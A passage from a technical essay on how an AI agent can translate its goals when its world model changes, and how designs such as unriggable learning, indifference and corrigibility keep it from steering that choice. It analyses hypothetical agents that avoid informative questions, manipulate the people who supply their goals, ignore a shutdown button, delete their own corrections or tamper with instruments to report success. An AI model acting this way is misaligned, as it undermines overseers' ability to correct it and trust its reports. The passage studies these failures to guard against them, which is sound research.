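The requirement that the two models agree on observables is a more serious difficulty, since an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something better. Even in the diamond example, the two models gave slightly different probabilities that carbon would turn to gas when burned. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a small disagreement in predictions can cause a large error in translation.

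Its counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. The first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second's is empty because, in its view, the input and output share nothing. The agents' predictive distributions are about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

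One reader of that post doubted that this is a flaw, because a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about the whole brain. That seems reasonable for beliefs, but if an agent's goal was stated in terms of the message, the change would leave the goal with nothing to refer to.

There are partial remedies. The post constructs a different pair of natural latents for the channel. They still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the input and output differs by only about 100 bits. In the general version of this result, the error bound grows with the number of observed variables. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) shows that if a latent variable stays natural as the weights on the distributions in a mixture change, it is approximately natural for each distribution separately. The agent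 can instead restrict itself to observables on which both models agree exactly, and so rely on the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

The agent must also divide the observables in the same way under both models. Wentworth and Lorell point out that treating 1,000 rolls of a die as separate observables gives a poor error bound for its bias, while grouping them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one. An agent free to choose the division could try many and keep the one that led to the goal easiest to satisfy. That would be interpretation shopping at an earlier stage, so the agent must also choose the division without regard to attainable value.

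Finally, the goal may concern something that isn't a natural latent. A reader in the *Natural Latents* discussion remarked that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining. The amount of diamond in the universe raises a different problem. If X₁ and X₂ are two regions of space, knowing how much diamond is in one tells us little about how much is in the other, so we can't work out the total from either region alone. The quantity that the diamond maker wants to increase is therefore not a natural latent, even if the kind of substance is.

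Choosing two times instead of two places helps a little. Wentworth and Lorell expect quantities that a system conserves for a long time to be approximate natural latents between its earlier and later states. The number of diamonds in a sealed vault might qualify. But a diamond maker is supposed to change that number, and once it starts, one can no longer infer tomorrow's count from today's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are more complicated than single natural latents, and proposes building them from several.

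### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a whole system of latent variables at once. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags showing which questions it bears on. A visitor asks several questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. Putting information relevant to several questions into one shared notebook therefore helps, because the clerk would otherwise fetch it more than once.

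In the mathematical theory, the questions are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces length. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from the two words for that topic, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The table shows how many bits each of three ways to store the result uses.

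| Question about | Information in the answer | Each word stored whole | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only a topic notebook tagged with all three words gives a perfect condensation. The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

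Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree in the following sense. For any set of words, the latent variables tagged with all of them in one condensation are jointly a function of those tagged with all of them in the other. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case with only one shared latent variable.

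The theorem has to refer to collections of latent variables because individual ones need not match across models. In Kirchner's example, one model might record word 2 with a bit that separates cat and hammer from dog and saw. Another might use a bit that separates cat and saw from dog and hammer. Neither bit alone determines the other, but either bit together with the topic does. A goal stated in terms of the first bit therefore has only one translation, provided the agent also looks at the topic.

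Agreement is looser when condensation is imperfect. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat says that latent variables should pair off one to one if they are well separated, meaning roughly that no two of them bear on nearly the same observations. Without this condition, a small set of latent variables in one model determines each latent variable in the other. His example is a random walk, in which a particle moves up or down at random at each step. One model might describe the walk by the particle's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might use slightly different times. Both models are legitimate, but their variables don't correspond exactly. A goal about the particle's position at a time used by one model is uncertain when expressed in the other model's coarse variables, which again leaves a choice of translation.

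Demski warns that perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. He also notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and natural latents depend on such a division too.

Kirchner's experiments illustrate this dependence. They used the condensation score to compare methods for extracting concepts from language models, including the small model GPT-2. With word positions as the variables, the score revealed shared concepts in the opening words of children's stories, where "once upon a time" tends to occupy the same positions, but almost none in random stretches of web text. The experiments did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the part of the theory that would matter most for translating a goal.

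### Running the same search in every model

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another approach in Arbital's entry on ontology identification. The agent keeps a program that can find diamond in a world model and reruns it whenever the model changes. The agent never has to translate the old model's states, so translation errors don't build up.

The program might search by description, for example by looking for objects made of six each of three kinds of smaller object, with each bonded to four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement. This would pick out carbon whatever the new model calls it, but requiring six neutrons would exclude the heavier isotopes. The program could instead search by cause, looking for whatever produces pictures of diamonds.

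Both versions need models that a program can inspect. If the agent's model is an arbitrary computer program that predicts what its webcam will show, no general method can find the part that represents diamonds. Yudkowsky therefore suggests restricting the agent to a more transparent kind of model, such as a network that records which variables influence which. He admits this could also fail if the only natural way to represent the world in such a network is to have it simulate another program.

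Neither search guarantees a single result. A picture of a diamond has many causes, including the camera and the lighting. Yudkowsky also mentions that a distant superintelligence could simulate copies of the agent and so make itself the most probable cause of whatever the agent sees. When a search finds several matches, he would have the agent ask its programmers rather than average over the matches, as de Blanc's probabilistic φ does.

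The two approaches could be combined, though neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth and Lorell propose it. The fixed program could search each new model for a variable that mediates between two specified observables and can be determined from either one alone. As long as the models made the same predictions about those observables, any two variables it found would determine each other. This might work for the temperature of a gas. For diamond, the designers would first have to find suitable observables and a way to get from the kind of substance to the amount of it.

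## Keeping the agent's actions from steering the choice

De Blanc's score and the natural-latent theorem both take the new model as given. In practice, the agent builds that model from evidence it chooses to collect, so it can steer even a value-blind rule toward an easy reading. For example, an agent could avoid buying a mass spectrometer so that it doesn't learn about isotopes.

The closest research is on agents that act while learning their goals from people. Its conditions for preventing an agent from steering what it learns can also apply to the choice of φ, although it doesn't cover translation between world models.

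### An agent that would rather not ask

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one unit under the goal that values it. Before acting, it can ask which goal is right and learn the answer for certain.

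The agent needs a way to value an action when it is uncertain about its goal:

```
value of action a  =  Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w)
```

Here e is the evidence so far, w is a possible course of events, u is a candidate utility function and C(u) is the claim that u is the correct one. The last factor is the probability that u is correct in world w, given any answer the agent hears there.

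A designer could easily use the agent's present probabilities for that factor instead, so that both goals keep a weight of one half whatever the answer is. If the answer is "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. The agent judges its future actions by its present values. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. Under the correct formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

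In the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, even the correct formula fails. The agent's values are evenly split between cake and death, and it has worked out that the answer will be "cake" if it asks which is right. This prediction has no effect on its values until someone gives the answer. If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes had been easier to make, it would have schemed to be told "cake".

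### Conserving expected values

An agent that follows probability theory can't treat facts this way. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should already be convinced today. More generally, the average of its possible future probabilities must equal its present probability, a rule called conservation of expected evidence.

Armstrong's first remedy imposes the same requirement on goals, so that no action may change the expected probability that a goal is correct. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent may still ask a question that moves the probability that cake is the correct goal from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely. If it is sure the answer will be "cake", it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

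Armstrong then shows that this fails for statements that mix facts with values. Suppose one of cake and death is easy to make and the other is hard, with even odds on which is easy. The agent can make three of the easy item or one of the hard item, and it will learn which is which before it acts. A reliable source may also tell it whether the valuable item is the easy one or the hard one.

| What the agent hears | What it makes | Expected utility |
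|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three of the easy item | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| "The moral value is the easy one" | Three of the easy item | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| "The moral value is the hard one" | One of the hard item | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The agent will try hard to be told that the easy item is the moral one, and to avoid being told the opposite, even though neither statement changes the probability of either goal. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard item, so both goals stay at one half and the agent conserves expected ethics. For an agent choosing between readings of its goal, "the moral value is the easy one" would amount to an instruction to choose whichever reading is easiest to satisfy.

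The forum post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* describes a version in which the agent gets one attempt. It always succeeds at the easy task but has only a one-in-ten chance at the hard one. If it doesn't know which is which, its expected utility is 0.275. Once it hears that the right goal is the hard task, its expected utility can't exceed 0.1 whatever else it learns, so it would have preferred to silence the speaker.

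A reader of that post objected that conservation of expected evidence should already prevent this. A reply in the thread compares the agent to a child who knows its mother would forbid it to take a cookie, but who considers taking one wrong only after she has said so. The child therefore takes the cookie without asking.

Armstrong's solution is to require conservation given any fact h:

```
E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ]  =  P(C(u) | h)      for every goal u, action a and fact h
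```

Under this condition, if the agent foresees being told that the hard item is the moral one, it must already assign zero probability to death being the right goal, given that death is easy. Avoiding the speaker therefore no longer helps it.

Conditioning on facts also rules out some crude interference. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* describes a robot that rewires people to answer at random, and another that predicts people's answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones. If both answers were equally likely at the start, neither robot changes the expected probability of any goal. Both violate the conditional version if h can include how a person would have answered if left alone.

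Armstrong says he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the conditional version. He also suspects it may be too strong, in which case designers would have to restrict which facts h can stand for. He therefore turns to a different design, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses goal learning in general. Its reward functions assign a number to each complete history of actions and observations, as a utility function would. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function after each complete history. A companion post, *Learning and manipulating learning*, points out that this definition of a learning process is so broad that it even covers an AI that writes down its own goal.

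Two conditions separate the better processes from the rest:

```
unriggable:        Σ_h P(h | π) · R̄(h)  is the same for every policy π

uninfluenceable:   P(R | h)  =  Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)
```

Here h is a complete history, π is the agent's policy and μ is a possible environment. R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. A process is unriggable if no policy can shift the expected reward function, from the start or any later point. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, so the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. In a causal diagram of an uninfluenceable process, no path of arrows leads from the policy to the reward function.

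Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Life as a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and life as a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. This procedure can meet both conditions, only one, or neither, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance the mother answers "banker" | Chance the father answers "banker" | The process is |
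|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, with even odds | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents answer independently, they may disagree, and then the environment alone doesn't determine the right goal. In one such environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of that career without knowing what the father would say, so "banker" must be the right goal in this environment. But a child in the same environment who hears "doctor" from the father becomes just as certain of that career, so "doctor" must be the right goal too.

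An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent's goal is to lose, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

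Armstrong's conditional version of conservation would rule this out because, given that the coin lands heads, the agent's goal is a win for white without the swap and a win for black with it.

Riggable processes have a worse problem, because the agent may choose an action that is worse under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child's mother will answer "banker", its father will answer "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. Under the banker's reward function, the child gets 10 if it asks its father and 9 if it asks its mother. Under the doctor's, it gets 1 if it asks its father and 0 if it asks its mother. Asking the father is better under both. The child still asks its mother, because her answer selects the banker's reward function, which gives it 9, while its father's answer would select the doctor's, which would give it 1.

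Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. They also prove that, for every riggable process, systematically replacing its reward functions with certain others would make such a sacrifice optimal.

### How close the two conditions are

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The construction may need a larger set of environments, including some that are impossible.

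The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the result by comparing two cases. In the first, the child's parents answer independently when asked which career the child should pursue. In the second, a ghost has already chosen the career and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer with the same probability in both cases, but in the second its goal is a fact about the environment.

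The chess example can be retold in a similar way, although Armstrong and colleagues don't do so. Suppose a judge has secretly decided which colour should win, and the agent's action determines only whether it plays that colour or the other. The probabilities are the same as in the original game, and the agent still prefers to play the other colour and lose. But here losing is a legitimate way to bring about the result the judge wanted. The theorem guarantees that some such story fits the agent's behaviour, but the story may be false.

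Which story is true matters once the agent learns more. If the child finds its mother's diary, it may be able to predict her answer better than its father's, and its choice of whom to ask then changes its expected career. The ghost's diary would change the expected answer from both parents equally. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process is unstable, because further true information tends to make it riggable. This instability is a serious weakness for an agent in an ontological crisis, because the agent is learning a great deal about how its environment works.

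### The goal that would have been written down

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain the method with an envelope. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. It can't affect what the envelope contains. If we tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one itself. The solution is to tell it to maximise the reward function people would have written in the next hour if they had not turned it on. The agent can still write its own, but doing so gives it no information about what they would have written.

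In general, the designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, the new process gives each reward function the average probability that the original process would have given it if the agent had followed the default policy there. These probabilities depend only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

They tested this counterfactual construction in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting position, and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north of the start, and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. An agent that has asked nobody gives the two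 goals equal weight.

A standard agent used this process unchanged. A counterfactual agent used a default policy of moving east three times, which leads to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said. Both agents learned by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The table gives the rewards for the policies they learned. "Nominal" reward uses the goal that the standard agent ends up with, and "true" reward uses the mother's answer.

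| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Parents answer independently | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
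| Parents agree, with even odds | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent knows this in advance but still wastes four moves going to her first, because "banker" becomes its goal only after she says it. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. It keeps its goals evenly split and takes the money, for a nominal reward of half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Judged by the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing, so the agent's true reward is −0.1. This is the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, in an agent that learned the behaviour by itself.

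When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, which brings the average true reward down to 2.45.

The mother's answer counts as correct here only because the default policy leads to her. If the default had been to move west, the father's answer would have been correct. So although the experiment shows that the counterfactual agent has no reason to avoid questions or ask needless ones, it can't show that the designers chose the right default.

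### Steering a translation

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss translation, but their analysis extends to it if the readings U∘φ replace the reward functions. The agent's history includes the experiments it has run, and it learns its new model O₁ from them. A rule for choosing φ then determines a reading from O₁. Together, these steps assign a reading to each history, so they form a learning process in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and we can ask whether that process is riggable.

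In the diamond maker example, the agent can attain a value of 100 if any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, and 80 if only carbon-12 does. Suppose the broader reading has the lower mismatch score on present evidence, but a measurement that uses no resources has a 40% chance of reversing the order. The agent always adopts the reading with the lower score, and it judges its plans by the reading it will end up with.

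If the agent skips the measurement, it can reach 100. If it measures, it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. It therefore refuses information about what its goal means, even though measuring would use no resources. Suppose instead that the carbon-12 reading is ahead, with the same 40% chance of a reversal. The agent then expects 88 if it measures and 80 if it doesn't, so it measures. If it could repeat a noisy measurement, it could keep measuring until the easier reading was ahead and then stop.

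The rule is value-blind in all these cases because the score never uses attainable value. But it is riggable because it treats a reading with a 60% chance of being the better fit as if it were certain, so measuring changes the expected reading.

An agent that gave the two readings weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would behave better. Without measuring, it would do best to make pure carbon-12 diamond, which counts under both readings and yields 80, while ordinary diamond yields 60. But it would measure first, because doing so yields an expected 92. De Blanc's probabilistic φ can represent such a mixture, because averaging the utilities under two translations gives the same result as averaging the translations. However, his probabilities describe how well states match, not the agent's uncertainty about which translation is right.

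*Learning and manipulating learning* has a similar example. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it meets two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose it plans to find out which guard is honest and adopt that guard's answer once it is sure. If it expects to hear "cake" but finds death easier to provide, it can stop investigating just before it is sure and so avoid adopting that answer. Asking a guard at random and adopting the answer is a proper learning process, although it may well teach the AI the wrong goal.

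The counterfactual construction suggests a stronger remedy. The designers could fix a series of experiments in advance and define the correct reading as the one that would score lowest after that series, whether or not the agent carried it out. The agent could run any other experiments, but they would only help it predict the result of the series.

The description of the series would still have to make sense in the new model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process based on "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", a problem they leave aside. An agent in an ontological crisis may have to translate these terms too. De Blanc's setting partly avoids the difficulty, because the agent has the same actions and sensor readings in both models. The designers could write the series as a plain list of actions, like the three moves east in the grid. But they couldn't include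 experiments with an instrument that nobody had invented yet.

### Blindness and influence are independent

A value-blind rule can still let the agent steer the outcome, as in the measurement example, and an uninfluenceable rule can still be interpretation shopping. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, a rule could adopt whichever reading of "right end" is easiest to satisfy from the cell where the agent began. The agent cannot influence that choice, because it depends only on the corridor's layout and the starting cell, which no action can change.

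| | The agent's actions can't change the outcome | The agent's actions can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule ignores attainable value** | Lowest mismatch score after a fixed series of experiments | Lowest mismatch score on whatever evidence the agent has collected |
| **The rule uses attainable value** | Easiest reading from the cell where the agent started | Easiest reading from the cell where the agent is now |

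The rule that uses the agent's present cell fails in both ways. When the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 4, the easiest reading changes from the left end to the last two cells. Similarly, the AI in the guard story writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and then treats the word as the truth.

Armstrong and colleagues describe unriggability as a property that prevents the agent from steering its learning toward a reward function that is easier to optimise. This is correct, but it covers only steering by the agent's actions. It does not rule out a preference for easy goals that the designers build into the process itself, which leaves the agent nothing to steer. The rule based on the starting cell even passes Armstrong's conditional test, because every action leads to the same reading once the facts are given.

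The two properties therefore need separate tests. Changing the agent's costs shows whether a rule uses attainable value. To test whether the agent can steer the rule, researchers can change which experiments the agent runs and compare the average reading over many simulated environments. If the average changes, the process is riggable, but even if it doesn't, the process may still be influenceable, as in the chess example.

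### What uninfluenceability leaves open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of the view that an agent can't rig a process if it has a prior over goals and updates it by the rules of probability. His comments appear in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He considers assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a fixed reward function that it doesn't know. He argues that an optimal policy in such a game must conserve expected evidence about that function.

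The post replies that some processes only look like this. For example, an AI that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on what its programmer says has a prior and an update rule, but it can rig the process by influencing the programmer. Shah agrees that a bad prior or update rule can still cause trouble, which narrows his claim. The post also argues that observations alone never establish what people prefer, so the AI needs "bridging assumptions" to connect the two. The mismatch score has the same function in translation, because facts about O₁ don't determine what the old goal means without a rule connecting the two.

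A process may also stop being uninfluenceable as the agent becomes more capable. *Reward function learning the value function* contrasts an agent that looks up its goal on a read-only list with one that can also write on the list, and warns that a more powerful agent can easily make a read-only list writable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gets a reward for admitting users who know a password to the secret parts of a forum. The process stays uninfluenceable if the bot can only ask users for the password. But if it can also tell them things, it has a reason to give them the password while supposedly asking for it. A diamond maker would gain a similar power if it could recalibrate the instruments that supply the data for its new model.

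A process that stays uninfluenceable protects the choice of goal, but not the people the goal may involve. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a process that, from the start, gives a probability of 1 to a reward function measuring how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The agent can't change this goal, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find a related problem when people's preferences change. One of the eight objectives they compare judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing, which resembles the counterfactual construction. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. He would have kept this ambition without the AI, so the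 objective rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry, even though he will hate the life once he has it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk encouraging unwanted influence or are so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many settings.

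## Fixing the rule before the new model is known

A value-blind rule gives little protection if the agent can see what each possible rule would select before it commits to one. Suppose the diamond maker has twenty ways to score how well its two models fit together. None of them uses attainable value, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of favouring the silicon reading. If the agent commits to one score before seeing any results, it has a 10% chance of ending up making silicon. If it sees all the results first, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one score favours silicon, and the agent can then adopt that score.

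Anyone who inspected only the adopted score would call it value-blind. Changing the price of silicon afterwards wouldn't reveal the agent's bias either, because the score would keep selecting the same translation. A tester would have to change the price before the agent picked its rule.

Designers can prevent this by fixing the rule, or its results, before the agent has a new model to interpret. They also need some reason to expect the agent to keep to what they fixed.

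### Translating the goal in advance

De Blanc would have programmers describe a whole family of models with a few parameters and write U for one member that they understand. An automatic procedure then translates U into every other member before they switch the agent on. In his corridor example, the parameter could be the number of cells, and the programmers could store a translation for every length up to twenty. The agent would then value a policy π as follows:

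```
value of π  =  Σ_i P(O_i) · E_i[ U∘φ_i | π ]
```

Here O_i is a model in the family, P(O_i) is its current probability and φ_i is its stored translation. When the agent discovers a fifth cell, the probabilities change but the translations don't.

Fixing the rule in advance also limits what the agent can gain by choosing its evidence. The reading depends only on which model is true, so the process is uninfluenceable as Armstrong and colleagues define it. De Blanc, who wrote earlier, doesn't make this argument. The diamond maker would no longer have a reason to refuse a free measurement.

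Advance translation lets the programmers inspect the readings and reject an absurd one before it does harm, but they have to list the models and compute a translation for each. It takes less work to store the rule and let the agent compute φ when it needs it. De Blanc's score applies to any finite-state model with the same actions and sensors, including models nobody thought to list. But the programmers would then be committed to readings they had never seen.

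### Keeping the old model

Another option is to let the agent rate outcomes only in its original model. The strictest version forbids the agent from using any other model. This produces the diamond maker that believes only in classical atoms and tries to make diamond outside an imagined giant computer. Yudkowsky calls this agent AIXI-atomic, after AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations.

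Yudkowsky points out that a different agent would behave in the same way. This agent accepts nuclear physics but gives every nuclear universe the same utility, c. Its expected utility then has two parts:

```
Σ_w P(w)·U(w)  =  c · P(nuclear)  +  Σ_{atomic w} P(w)·U(w)
```

No plan can change whether the universe has nuclei, so the first part is the same for every plan and doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent therefore cares only about universes with fundamental atoms. Even if it gave them a total probability of one in a million, it would sacrifice any amount of diamond in the world we see for a small expected gain outside the supposed computer.

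Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a general version of this equivalence. If an agent can't influence the probability of an event, giving it a constant reward whenever the event occurs has the same effect on its behaviour as making it believe the event is impossible. They propose this as a way to control agents, because designers may want an agent to ignore some possibility, but AIXI-atomic ignores the kind of universe it is actually in.

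A milder version lets the agent use any model for prediction but requires it to convert each predicted outcome into the old model before rating it. This avoids the giant computer, but the conversion requires a translation φ, which the agent still has to choose.

Keeping a copy of the old model does help in another way, because the agent can translate later models directly into it instead of going back one model at a time. If an agent went through ten models, each step back misplaced 5% of states at random, and later steps never corrected the errors, the chain would misplace about 40%. Direct translation avoids this build-up, but it has to match models that may have very little in common.

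### Compensating the agent for the change

A third approach lets the goal change but removes the agent's interest in how it changes. Armstrong designed it for an agent that maximises a utility function u until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility function becomes:

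```
U  =  v  −  E(v | u→v)  +  E(u | u→u)  +  C
```

- v is the function the agent maximises from then on.
- E(v | u→v) is the amount of v it expects to achieve if the change goes through. Subtracting this cancels any benefit from switching to an easy goal.
- E(u | u→u) is the amount of u it would expect if the signal were blocked. Adding this makes up for the goal it gives up.
- C is a constant left over from earlier changes.

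Suppose u is the six-proton reading of "carbon", worth 100. If the agent switches to the carbon-12 reading, it expects 80 − 80 + 100 = 100. If it switches to the silicon reading, it expects 1,000 − 1,000 + 100 = 100. It therefore gains nothing by steering the choice towards silicon. The attainable value of v cancels out of the formula, so some other rule still has to select v.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a similar correction works on a robot that gives wristbands to concert-goers old enough to drink. The robot later serves drinks and earns a reward for each one it gives to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are adults, and judging a guest by appearance gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, but 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, even though a human checks 1% of guests and penalises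 mistakes. With the correction, it goes back to judging guests by appearance.

Armstrong proves that his agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the change and of v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility. Armstrong acknowledges a drawback, which is that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Before the change, it plans as if the signal will be blocked, although that almost never happens. For example, if it can make 10 blocks of diamond today or 12 next week, it will wait, even if it knows that its goal will change in between. It will then make none, because it will have a different goal by next week.

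The agent may also neglect the machinery that changes its goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove that, under a simpler compensation scheme, an agent with a shutdown button would accept any loss in its ability to shut down for any gain, however small, in its ordinary goal. For example, if it wrote software to control heavy machinery, it would spend no effort on making the machines stop when someone pressed the button. A diamond maker built this way might delete its copy of the old model to free memory, and then have nothing to translate from. Soares and colleagues think Armstrong's version avoids this problem. Armstrong still lists it as a concern, though he thinks a small change might resolve it.

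The simpler scheme also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The scheme credits the agent with the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads, so building the arm is worth 10. Armstrong's formula seems to avoid this if the agent calculates the compensation after the toss, because an agent whose signal was blocked after tails would still get nothing.

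Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent could delete the correction itself without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest making it more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new goal. But this brings back a small incentive for interpretation shopping, which they don't discuss. If the agent subtracts only 99% of that value, the carbon-12 reading is worth 100.8 and the silicon reading 110.

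### Why a later agent would keep the rule

A commitment is useful only if the agent still follows it when an easier reading becomes available. Everitt and colleagues give a reason to expect this from some agents. Unlike their chess program that set its own utility to 1, a "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and accounts for how changing itself would change its later moves. It wouldn't set its utility to 1, because a program that gets full utility for any move would win fewer games. They prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function.

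The theorem doesn't automatically apply to an ontological crisis. Everitt and colleagues define utility over histories of actions and sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. A function that counts type-6 objects loses its meaning, so an agent with only that function can't use it to judge a future described in terms of nuclei. The theorem therefore gives the agent no reason to reject the silicon reading.

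One way to close this gap is to make the translation rule part of the goal, an option Everitt and colleagues don't discuss. The agent would then maximise U as translated by whichever φ has the lowest mismatch score. It would have, from the start, a single utility function that applies to every model the score can handle. Replacing the rule in order to make silicon would produce no diamond according to that function.

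If the rule is instead a separate program that overwrites the utility function after each discovery, the agent has a reason to delete the program. Everitt and colleagues warn that when learning changes a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

The theorem also depends on several conditions:

- The agent must foresee how modifying itself would affect its future actions. An agent that doesn't is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
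- It must choose optimally. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Inaccurate knowledge doesn't have this effect.
- Its beliefs about the environment and its utility function must not depend on which modifications it has made.
- The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. Its later policies may behave badly in others.

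Even if all of these hold, the agent may tamper with what it observes. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software to report wins, just as the diamond maker could recalibrate its instruments.

### A precedent in clinical trials

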